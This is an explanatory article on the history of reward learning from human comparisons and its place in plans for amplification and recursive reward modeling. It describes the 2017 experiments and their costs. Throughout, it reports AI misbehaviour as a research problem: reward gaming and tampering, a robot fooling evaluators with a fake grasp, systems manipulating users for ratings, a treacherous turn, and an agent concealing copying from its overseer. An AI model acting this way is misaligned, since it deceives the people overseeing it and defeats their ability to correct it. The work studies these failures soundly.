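# Reward learning as the first step toward amplification and recursive reward modeling

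## What is a learned reward model, and what was it supposed to lead to?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the behavior of an AI system. Developers train it on people's judgments of samples of that behavior, then use its score as the reward for training the system further. This procedure is called reward learning, or reward modeling. In its best-known form, which later became common under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two samples and pick the better one. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a demonstration of it in 2017, on video games and simulated robots. In papers the following year, several of them made reward learning part of a longer plan to train AI systems on work that no person could judge alone.

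### Rewards written by hand

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ (such as a camera image) and takes an action $a_t$ (such as moving an arm). Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. A reward function $r$ assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts the policy to make the sum $r(o_1,a_1)+r(o_2,a_2)+\dots$ as large as possible. In the standard set-up, the designer conveys what they want only through $r$.

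Games suit this arrangement because they have a built-in score, which household work lacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it is unclear what that function should be. Suppose the designer awards one point for every second in which the camera shows a spotless surface. The robot can earn these points by wiping the table, but it can earn just as many by sweeping the crockery onto the floor or draping a white cloth over the mess. The designer can add penalties for broken plates and for using the cloth, but each penalty deals only with a trick that somebody has already thought of.

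A measure like "the camera shows no dirt" is a proxy, meaning that it is easy to compute and usually goes along with what the designer wants. Reward hacking is behavior that earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an office-cleaning robot, which might shut off its vision if it is rewarded for seeing no messes, or make new messes if it is rewarded for each one it cleans up. Normally, a robot that cleans more also uses more bleach, so bleach consumption looks like a reasonable measure of work done. But if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it can earn as much reward by pouring bleach down the drain as by cleaning. A measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law.

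Amodei and colleagues argue that these failures have general causes and shouldn't be blamed on the designer in each case. An agent's sensors give only a partial view of what matters, and the more complicated the agent and its options, the greater the chance that some exploitable flaw exists. Training is a search for whatever scores highest, so a more capable agent is better at finding the flaw.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) later divided reward hacking into two kinds. In reward gaming, the reward function gives a high value to bad behavior, and the agent behaves that way. The white cloth is an example. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for instance by changing the stored number. A better reward function helps against gaming but does little against tampering, which calls for secure software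 and hardware. The paper also notes that a designer cannot simply forbid surprising solutions, because a surprising solution may be what the designer hoped for, like move 37, with which AlphaGo turned a game of Go in its favor.

### Rewards learned from people

Most people can tell a clean table from a dirty one, though few could write the difference down as a formula over camera pixels. Reward learning therefore uses people's judgments to train a network, called the reward model. A person watches two short clips of the robot at work and indicates which is better. After many such comparisons, the reward model learns to assign higher total scores to the clips that people preferred. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on these scores, as it would on a hand-written reward. Both kinds of training continue at the same time, so when the robot discovers the white cloth, clips of it appear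 in the comparisons, the person judges them worse, and the reward model learns to score them lower.

The reward model also saves human labor. Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. The reward model extends people's judgments to behavior no one has seen, so judging a small sample can be enough. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions.

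This arrangement separates the goal from the means of reaching it. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's 2017 announcement by Leike, Martic and Legg, already made this point. In 2018, Leike and colleagues wrote that the reward model learns what to achieve (the "What?") and the policy learns how to achieve it (the "How?"). They identify several practical benefits. Engineers can switch to a stronger learning algorithm without collecting the human judgments again. When something goes wrong, they can check whether the reward model learned the wrong goal or the policy failed to pursue the right one. And the person giving feedback does not have to work out which of the robot's movements led to the good result, since the learning algorithm does that.

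The division also lets people train systems to do things they cannot do themselves, because they only have to judge the results. A robot that learns by imitation needs someone who can demonstrate the task, and its performance will tend to stay near the demonstrator's. Training by judging results depends on Leike and colleagues' explicit assumption that, for many tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They concede exceptions, such as a bare yes-or-no answer to a hard question, which is no easier to check than to produce. But they argue that checking becomes easier than producing the answer once the user also asks for an explanation. The approach also assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from feedback.

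A learned reward is still a proxy, however, and it can fail in two ways. First, the reward model may misjudge behavior unlike anything in its training data, and the policy may drift toward that behavior. Leike and colleagues call this kind of gaming possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. The obvious remedy is to collect more feedback during training. Second, the human evaluator may misjudge the behavior. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) acknowledged that the method works only as well as the evaluator's sense of what correct behavior looks like. It described a simulated robot that placed its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Adding a visual cue for depth was enough to correct the evaluators' judgments. More comparisons from evaluators who still could not see the difference would have made the reward model more confident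 in the same mistake.

### Three kinds of training signal

Reward learning therefore works only for tasks that humans can judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) classifies tasks by the source of their training signal. A training signal is any information a learning system receives about how well it is doing, whether a reward or a correct answer to copy. For each source, the paper gives one example from reinforcement learning and one from supervised learning, in which a system learns from inputs paired with correct answers.

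| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond-human signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

A task has an algorithmic signal when a program can evaluate the result. For example, a program can use the rules of Go to determine who won, and a few lines of code can check whether a list of numbers is in order.

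There is no such program for driving "well", but passengers recognize good driving and can demonstrate or judge it. For a task like this, the signal comes from people, and reward learning supplies that signal. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues described reinforcement learning from human signals as a field researchers were only beginning to explore, and listed the 2017 experiments among the early efforts.

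Designing a city's transit system is harder in a different way, because a person shown two complete plans, with timetables and forecasts of where people will live, cannot reliably say which would serve the city better. Christiano and colleagues give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as further examples. One person can neither do such work nor take in enough information to judge someone else's attempt. A government could in principle adopt a policy and measure economic growth several years later, but a learning system that needs many thousands of evaluations cannot wait years for each one. The researchers wrote that there seemed to be no general way to get a training signal for tasks of this kind.

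In practice, they warned, developers faced with such a task tend to pick a short-term proxy and train on that. Their example is a system meant to benefit society in the long term but rewarded for the satisfaction that users report. Under heavy optimization, it may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is the bleach problem again, but harder to detect, which matters a great deal for the plan. Anyone who walks into the office can see that the robot has poured the bleach away. An ordinary human check of the transit plan or the satisfied users may miss the problem, and a reward model trained on those checks would miss it too.

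Which column a task belongs in depends partly on the help available to the person judging it. An engineer with a good simulation can assess a timetable that the same engineer could not assess by hand. If AI systems could provide such help, people could judge some of the work in the right-hand column, and reward learning could then be used for it.

### What "scalable oversight" first meant

This problem is now usually called scalable oversight. It is the problem of supervising AI systems when good judgments take a lot of time or money, or are beyond what an unaided person can give. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used it only for the case where a designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, but lacks the time or money to do so often. The paper treated writing down the wrong objective as a separate problem.

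"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates the problem with an office-cleaning robot. The best measure of the robot's work might be how pleased the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody will do that for every training run, so the robot has to learn mostly from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. The robot should also throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle doubtful cases, but the robot cannot ask about every object.

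"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions but is judged on its performance across all of them. One approach it lists, supervised reward learning, is recognizably the later reward model. A network is trained to predict the reward from the occasions where it is known, and its predictions are used everywhere else, allowing for their uncertainty. The paper also suggests that rare but reliable checks might encourage the agent to be open. If a robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's first impression becomes a worse predictor of what a thorough inspection would find, and so less useful to the robot as a signal.

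That hope assumes that an inspection would find the mess. In the problem as stated in 2016, good judgments exist but are hard to obtain in quantity, and a reward model can help by extending a few of them to a great deal of behavior. By 2018 the emphasis had moved. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the observation that human judging can fail when a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. Collecting more judgments doesn't help in that case, because they would be just as poor. The two problems overlap, since a judgment that takes a whole city ten years to reach is hardly more useful for training than no judgment. But making a few judgments go further doesn't solve the second problem, which requires a better judge.

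### The people and the plan

A small group of researchers who often wrote together did most of this early work. Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, and Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with others. By the time of the 2017 experiments both were at OpenAI, and their co-authors on that work included Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, also at OpenAI, was lead author on the 2018 paper on debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Leike spent four years at DeepMind working on human feedback and its extensions before moving to OpenAI in early 2021, according to Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Christiano, who for a time ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the end of 2021, as Filan (2021) reports.

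OpenAI and DeepMind shared a plan. Researchers would first learn to train AI systems on human judgments efficiently enough for the method to work on demanding tasks. They would then use those systems to help people judge work that they could not judge unaided, and train more capable systems on the better-informed judgments. The new systems would help people in turn, and repeating this process was meant to make human supervision grow along with the systems' abilities. OpenAI called its version iterated amplification, and DeepMind called its version recursive reward modeling.

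OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as in its very early stages and reported experiments only on toy problems. Leike and colleagues cautioned in their paper that success was not guaranteed, and that readers should treat the proposal as a set of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling could scale.

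## Why did the plan for amplification need reward learning first?

Amplification improves a person's judgment by giving that person AI assistants and more time to think. This makes each judgment take more work, and reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of them. If researchers had built the better judge first, they could not have collected enough of its judgments to train anything. Paul Christiano developed this argument between 2015 and early 2017, before OpenAI and DeepMind published their experiments with human comparisons. In 2023, when reward learning was in wide use, he gave a longer list of reasons, some of which match the texts of the time better than others.

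### The loop in ALBA

In February 2016 Christiano proposed ALBA, a scheme for building aligned AI, which tries to do what the people in charge of it want. Under ALBA, developers use earlier versions of a system to keep its overseer more capable than the system.

Christiano (2017), in *Scalable AI control*, reduced the loop to a few steps:

1. An expert, who at the start is simply a person, trains a weak agent. The expert can demonstrate the task, give feedback on the agent's attempts, or act normally while an algorithm infers what the expert is after.
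2. The expert and the agent work together and think for longer, so that they find better decisions.
3. This partnership takes over as the expert and trains another agent, and the cycle repeats.

Let $B_0$ be the person, $A_n$ the agent that comes out of round $n$, and $B_n$ the person working with copies of $A_n$. Each round then has two halves:

$$A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Train}(B_n), \qquad B_{n+1} = \mathrm{Amplify}(A_{n+1}).$$

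The agents $A_n$ are fast and the overseers $B_n$ are slow. Suppose the task is to draw up bus timetables, and a person can judge a timetable for one route. The first agent learns to handle single routes. The same person can then judge the timetable for a whole district by having several copies of the agent check one route each and taking an afternoon to compare their findings. Those judgments train the second agent to handle districts quickly, and the person can use copies of it to judge the timetable for a city.

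The loop works only if the overseer, which combines a human, the current agent and extra time, outperforms that agent alone while remaining aligned. Christiano listed this among the problems still to solve. If the overseer judges no better than the agent, the next agent has nothing more to learn and progress stalls. If the overseer is more capable but its aims have drifted, it passes the drift on to every later agent. Christiano also listed robust learning as an open problem, because an agent that behaves well in training but badly elsewhere would corrupt the overseer it later becomes part of.

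Another early objection was that whether an agent counts as aligned depends on what it can do, so developers cannot make an aligned agent more capable and call the result "still aligned". A reward function may fit human happiness in ordinary circumstances, and in the few strange ones that people can think up, but give no guidance about situations that only a far more capable agent could bring about. The objection does not rule out ALBA working well in practice. But if the objection is right, better reward learning does not help much, because a reward model can only reproduce the overseer's judgments, including those about situations the overseer does not understand.

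### The price of a judgment

Training is the resource-intensive half of each round. In a video game, a program computes the score with very little time or computing power, so a learning algorithm can use millions of scores. In ALBA, the score comes from a person who consults several copies of an AI system and deliberately takes longer to decide.

Suppose, for illustration, that training one agent takes a million judgments and that an overseer with assistants spends 30 minutes on each. That comes to 500,000 hours, or a year's work for 250 people at 2,000 hours each. If the overseer instead judges only 5,000 attempts, and developers train a reward model on those judgments to score the rest, the overseer's work falls to 2,500 hours, a little over one person's working year.

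Without a reward model, spreading the same 2,500 hours over a million judgments would give the overseer nine seconds for each. That may be enough time to choose between two short video clips, but not to put questions to assistants, read the answers and weigh them. Developers would have to drop the extra thinking that amplification is supposed to add. ALBA also repeats the training in every round. If developers kept the extra thinking, ten rounds would take 5 million hours without a reward model and 25,000 hours with one. Later rounds could take more time if the overseer consults more copies or thinks for longer.

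Collecting only 5,000 judgments saves time, but the reward model must still score the other 995,000 attempts much as the overseer would have. If reaching that standard took 200,000 judgments, the overseer would have to spend 100,000 hours. Researchers have to find out by experiment how few judgments a learner needs. They can start without an amplified overseer, because an ordinary person's time is already scarce enough to make the test realistic. Reward learning came first for a practical reason, because it was the part of the loop that researchers could build and measure with the AI systems they had.

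Christiano called the learning problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the setting with rare rewards that Amodei and colleagues had described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. By January 2017 he was listing semi-supervised learning among the open problems for bootstrapping reward functions. At least one colleague saw this as central to his proposal. In *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, Krakovna (2017) summarized the proposal as using semi-supervised learning to decrease reliance on human feedback. Her summary omits the bootstrapping loop that needing less feedback was meant to support.

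Efficiency also mattered to Christiano because of competition between developers. He wanted an aligned counterpart for whatever kind of AI turned out to work, and he wanted it to be nearly as efficient as the original and to stay so as the underlying methods improved. If it fell short, developers would have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI would gain influence. Society would then face a legal and political problem, whose difficulty would depend on how close researchers had come to meeting the standard. A safe method that needed half a million hours of expert time per agent would fall far short of it.

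### What should the overseer reward?

An efficient way to learn from an overseer's judgments doesn't determine what the overseer should judge. Christiano addressed this question in 2016 as the reward engineering problem, a name he took from Daniel Dewey. An agent $A$ acts in an environment and produces a transcript $\tau$ of the episode. An evaluation process assigns the transcript a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, and training pushes $A$ to maximize $r$. The evaluation process may consult a second agent, $H$, any number of times. $H$ is smarter than $A$ and makes good decisions. The problem is to design the evaluation so that $A$ earns the most reward by making good decisions too.

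Christiano deliberately allowed unlimited calls to $H$, which set aside the question of whether the evaluation was practical. He then acknowledged that it might require too many calls, so a working system would have to combine it with semi-supervised reinforcement learning and a way of learning to avoid catastrophes. This is one of the plainest statements from the period of how the parts fit together. The careful evaluation defines the goal, and the learner makes the system practical by needing that evaluation less often.

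He compared three ways of using $H$. In direct supervision, $H$ scores what $A$ did, or compares two attempts, as people did in the 2017 experiments. In imitation learning, $A$ learns to produce transcripts that resemble $H$'s own. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain $H$'s behavior, then trains $A$ on it.

Imitation works poorly when $H$ is much more skilled than $A$. In Christiano's example, $H$ stacks blocks into a tower quickly, and the tower falls one time in a hundred. $A$ is clumsier, and if it works at the same speed the tower falls every time. The best policy for $A$ may be to stack slowly, but $H$ never does that, so $A$ has no example to copy. A judge who looks at the finished tower can reward slow stacking without having demonstrated it.

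Inverse reinforcement learning has a different problem. If $H$ always builds a perfect tower, researchers can't tell from its behavior whether a short, stable tower is better than a tall, wobbly one. They would have to ask $H$ about such trade-offs, and would then need a model of how $H$'s answers relate to its goals. If they end up with a learned function that scores transcripts, they are using direct supervision again and face the same difficulties.

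ALBA needs a learner that can train on little supervision, but that need alone doesn't favor ratings over demonstrations. Christiano still listed imitation, expert feedback and inverse reinforcement learning as alternative ways for the expert to train the first agent. The tower of blocks example gives a reason to prefer judgments when the overseer is more skilled than the agent, as the overseer in ALBA always should be. Neither this example nor the need to limit supervision shows that the judgments must be comparisons between two short clips, as they were in the 2017 experiments.

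Direct supervision has a serious weakness of its own, because $A$ has information about how it produced its work that $H$ may not have. Suppose that $A$ has to draw an original picture, and copies an existing one with a few changes. $A$ needs to look at only one picture to make the copy, but $H$ might have to consider every picture in existence to detect it, so even a much smarter $H$ could miss it.

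Christiano's suggested remedy was to let $H$ see how $A$ arrived at its answer. This is simple if $A$ looked at a particular painting while it worked, because developers can show $H$ that painting. If $A$ memorized the painting during training, the evidence is somewhere in the network's weights and is much harder to present. Developers could also train $A$ to point out similarities between its picture and the images it learned from. But $A$ may get a lower score for a picture if it admits to copying, so training it to explain itself conflicts with training it to draw well. Christiano thought that doing both would take a new approach.

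A reward model repeats its overseer's mistakes, so efficient reward learning does not solve the problem of the forged picture. In Christiano's account, reward learning made careful judgments practical, but those judgments still had to be good. He thought researchers were unlikely to be able to train robustly beneficial reinforcement learning agents if they could not solve this problem in practice. He also believed that a solution would open a line of attack on the whole problem of aligning AI with human values.

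### What the researchers said in public

In a 2018 podcast interview, Christiano split the alignment problem into two parts, training an aligned system given an overseer smarter than the system, and producing such an overseer. He observed that most alignment techniques of the time implicitly relied on a person who could understand or evaluate what the AI was doing. Iterated amplification would begin with such a person overseeing a weak system, and then follow much the same loop as ALBA.

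The interviewer asked what prevented researchers from using amplification or debate straight away. Christiano answered mainly in terms of debate, which he thought had similar technical requirements. He said that consulting a human judge is extremely expensive, so a person cannot evaluate every game the two AI debaters play in training. Developers would have to train models to approximate the human judge, and to make use of less trusted evaluations and existing data. This is the cost argument of 2016 applied to a newer scheme, with a learned model of the judge replacing semi-supervised learning.

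However, he considered it realistic that researchers could fairly soon train a powerful AI with such a procedure, and he did not see cost as the biggest obstacle. He thought it was more important to find out whether doing so was a good idea, for example by testing whether human judges reach the truth when experts debate a subject the judges don't know. By then people had trained agents on a modest number of comparisons, which may explain why the cost of feedback worried him less than it had in 2016.

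Amodei's public case for the work was partly different. In early July 2017, according to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he held that the research most valuable for AI safety was also substantially valuable for solving present problems, and that people could pursue it like any other area of machine learning. That would justify reward learning even if nobody ever built an amplified overseer. People who followed his work could still find the longer plan. The notes to 80,000 Hours' *#3* (2017), a podcast interview with him from a careers-advice organization, linked to both the paper on human comparisons and Christiano's blog on alignment, though these links are weak evidence of how Amodei himself connected the two.

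Leike's case is similar. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *#23*, introduced their interview with him through his advice on how to become a research scientist at DeepMind. In the episode description, 80,000 Hours described his focus at the time as getting AI systems to learn good objective functions where people cannot easily specify them. Reward learning addresses that problem without a later stage. Eight months later, Leike and his co-authors published the paper on recursive reward modeling, which set out the later stage at length. Of these interviews, only Christiano's clearly presents learning from people as part of something larger.

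### The reasons given in 2023

In 2023 Christiano defended his work on reward learning between 2017 and 2020 against people in AI safety who thought it had done more harm than good, so he had a reason to present its purpose clearly and favorably. He traced his position to views he had held in 2015. He wrote that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people, perhaps with AI help, rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it to produce actions they rate highly.

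He expected simple versions of this to run into difficulties, and perhaps to fail completely, because consequences are hard to evaluate. A system might also behave well until it had an opportunity to do serious damage, then act too fast for anyone to correct it, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. But many of the proposed remedies also relied on learning from labor-intensive evaluations of actions. Debate and recursive reward modeling, for example, build directly on reward learning. Researchers could not implement anything more elaborate until they could train systems on this kind of feedback.

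Documents from the time support this reason well. The 2016 remark about combining careful evaluation with semi-supervised learning uses the same reasoning, as does the list of open problems in the January 2017 slides. Christiano had worked it out before the experiments took place, so he cannot have come up with it afterward to justify them.

He also argued in 2023 that researchers needed a basic version before they could productively study how it failed. The claim that training on human feedback would not fix some speculative problem will persuade few people if nobody has built such a system or observed the problem. Reasoning in advance can show that a failure is plausible, but only a working system can reduce the large uncertainties that remain. He added that much earlier alignment research was necessary only if learning from human feedback needed far too much data, so finding out whether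 it did would help researchers decide what to work on.

Practical experience was another reason to start with reward learning. Christiano wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, often dismissed plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano thought that some of those plans were not much more complicated than reward learning with AI assistants helping the human raters, and that engineers can build complicated things in small steps.

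Christiano came close to making this argument for starting with something simple in the 2018 interview. He said that researchers should try to align the kinds of AI that already existed until they either succeeded or learned why it was hard, and that solving a series of concrete problems would be good practice even if the field later abandoned those techniques. Amodei showed a similar attitude in 2017 when he said that people could work on safety like any other part of machine learning. The argument does not appear in the 2016 discussion of reward engineering or the January 2017 slides, both of which are about what a full solution would require. The evidence dates from the time of the work, but most of it comes from after the first experiments.

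The remaining reason concerns other researchers' skepticism. Christiano recalled that before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. Their objections were mundane, and they saw no point in studying the deeper problems of a method they did not expect to work. He wanted to show that it could work, partly so that others would take an interest in fixing its deeper problems. The texts from 2016 and early 2017 fit this account in treating the expense of feedback as an open technical problem, but they do not discuss what colleagues thought, so the only evidence of those opinions is his recollection of private conversations.

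One detail in the same recollection makes the account more believable. When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered running the first experiment without people. A program would have supplied the feedback, to show that an agent could learn from a practical amount of it. That design makes sense for someone whose main concern was how many judgments a learner needs, and who hoped to move on to a prototype of amplification. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling.

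## What did the 2017 experiments show, and what did their authors claim for them?

The 2017 experiments tested whether an agent could learn a demanding task from a few hundred to a few thousand quick human judgments. The agent nearly always could on simulated robots. Results on Atari video games were uneven, and the method could go badly wrong if the feedback stopped early in training. Christiano and colleagues presented it as a way to communicate complex goals to AI systems without much human effort, and did not mention amplification.

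### From comparisons to rewards

The method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
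3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far, and the first process uses the updated model.

The processes run asynchronously, so none waits for another to finish. The agent keeps practicing on the current reward model while the person works through the clips.

A person judges whole clips, but the policy needs a reward at every step. To get from one to the other, the researchers assumed that a person's chance of preferring a clip depends on its total reward. Let $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ be the two clips, and let $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$ be the reward model's score for one step. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

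$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2,a_t^2)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning pairwise choices into scores. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

Suppose a robot is learning to do a backflip. In one clip it gets halfway round, and the reward model's scores for the steps add up to 2. In the other it falls flat, and the scores add up to 1. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or about 73 percent. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because the probability depends only on the difference between the totals.

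Training then reduces the gap between these predictions and the person's actual choices, which the researchers measured by the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathrm{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big( \mu_1 \log p + \mu_2 \log (1-p) \big).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip of a pair. The label $\mu_1$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second, $\mu_2$ is the reverse, and both are one half for a tie. If the person picks the halfway flip, the pair adds $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, to the loss. If they pick the fall, the pair adds 1.31, and training changes the scores more.

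People also sometimes press the wrong key. If two clips' totals differ by 10, the basic formula gives the lower clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a single slip would add 10 to the loss. The researchers therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. This keeps the predicted chance of either answer at 5 percent or more, so no single comparison can add more than about 3 to the loss.

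The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. They showed clips rather than single frames because a person needs a moment to understand even one image, and watching a second or two of movement takes hardly any longer. In the robot tests, a comparison of two clips was considerably more useful for training the reward model than a comparison of two frames.

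### How well the agents learned

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a score. The researchers hid it from the agent and used it only to measure what the agent had learned. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and stopped telling the agent when a game ended, because even that would have revealed something about the goal.

Contractors received a short description of each task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. The researchers also ran versions in which a program made the comparisons using the hidden score, and trained other agents directly on that score as a benchmark.

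With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked better than the program's, apparently because people were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and learning to stand helped it learn to move. However, each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the eight tasks.

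The seven Atari games were harder. Contractors supplied 5,500 comparisons for each game. On most games, their answers worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and they often matched the results from 40 percent fewer comparisons by the program. Even with the program's answers, the agent came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on only four games, BeamRider, Pong, Seaquest and Qbert, and it learned more slowly on the last two. It never came close on Space Invaders or Breakout.

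In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car and so has little to learn from. The contractors rewarded any progress toward overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback outperformed the same learning algorithm trained on the true score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level.

DeepMind's announcement described the failures more bluntly than the paper did. Leike and colleagues wrote in the announcement that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, naming Qbert and Breakout. In the paper, Christiano and colleagues reported a Breakout score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons from the program, and counted this as substantial improvement.

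Some of the unevenness came from the algorithm that trained the policy. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept the same basic design for the reward model but used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. For agents that learned only from comparisons, with a program answering, they reported these game scores beside those from 2017:

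| Game | 2017 agent, 5,500 comparisons | 2018 agent, 6,800 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The additional comparisons do not explain the change in Enduro, because the 2018 agent still scored 1,400 in that game with half as many. A low score in one game is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the feedback unless researchers also check how well the policy learned from it.

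In a later essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike recalled thinking it "reasonably likely" that the method would not work. He wrote that training was fragile, that it took many attempts, and that Amodei's intuitions about tuning were important to getting the method to work on Atari games. He also wrote that the result replicated, and the 2018 experiments support that part of his recollection.

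### Teaching a behavior that has no score

Human feedback is meant to teach tasks for which nobody has a reward function, so the researchers also tested it on three such tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with the other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted its driving.

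In its announcement, OpenAI compared the backflip learned from human feedback with one trained on a hand-written reward function. The first required less than an hour of an evaluator's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Members of the team spent two hours writing the reward function for the second, which produced a less elegant backflip. The comparison rests on the team's own judgment of two videos, but it does show that an hour of human comparisons can compete with two hours of programming.

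These demonstrations are weaker evidence that non-experts can teach new behavior. DeepMind's announcement gave backflips as an example of what the system could learn from a non-expert, but according to the paper, the researchers provided the feedback for all three behaviors. The evidence that contractors can teach the system comes from the games and robot tasks that already had scores.

### What the feedback cost

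Christiano and colleagues estimated that about a day of computing for one Atari game cost $25. Five thousand comparisons took roughly five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They argued that further reductions in feedback would bring diminishing returns because the two costs were already similar. Halving the number of comparisons would have cut the total from $61 to $43.

They also claimed that a separate reward model reduced the amount of interaction needed from people by a factor of roughly a thousand. Their Atari settings allow a rough check. An agent trained for 50 million steps, equivalent to more than 900 hours of play. Each of the 5,500 comparisons showed a person two clips of 25 steps, for a total of 275,000 steps, or about five hours of video. People therefore watched about 1/180 of the play and gave about one answer for every 9,000 steps. A factor of a thousand lies between 180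 and 9,000, so the claim is reasonable as a round number, but the saving depends on whether one counts steps watched or answers given.

The price was also low because each judgment took a few seconds and required no expertise. If an overseer with AI assistants spent half an hour on each of the 5,500 comparisons, the labor would cost nearly $20,000 even at the minimum wage, while the computing would still cost $25. The experiments made ordinary human feedback affordable, but an amplified overseer's feedback could still be too expensive.

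Amodei still wanted to reduce the human effort that supervision required. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) quotes him suggesting semi-supervised learning and more informative feedback, such as language or letting people point to the parts of the screen that show good behavior.

Ibarz and colleagues tried one semi-supervised technique on the reward model and found little improvement and less stable training. Demonstrations, which were recordings of an expert playing, helped more and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Comparisons give only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores, agents made no progress from comparisons alone.

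### When the feedback stopped

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training and none afterward. The resulting Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The comparisons came from a program that knew the true score, so human error could not have caused this.

The early clips showed a beginner's play. As the policy improved, it reached situations that those clips did not cover, where the reward model had to extrapolate. The model had learned only part of the true reward, and the policy maximized that part. DeepMind's announcement described the rallies as reward hacking. In the paper, Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

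Collecting more comparisons before freezing the reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, which had received comparisons throughout training, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model was trained alongside them, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. During training, the reward they earned from the model rose while their actual game score collapsed.

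These reward models had already been used to train a successful agent. But a new agent does not follow the same path and may find a loophole that the first agent never reached, so nobody has marked it as bad. When Ibarz and colleagues kept collecting feedback, the game score sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, but they found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. They concluded that keeping a person in the loop effectively prevented reward hacking in Atari games.

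If the same pattern holds outside Atari, developers who plan many rounds of training cannot train a reward model in one round and reuse it in the next without updating it. They have to collect new judgments of each new agent, and the overseer has to be available for as long as the agent is learning.

### When the judge was part of the problem

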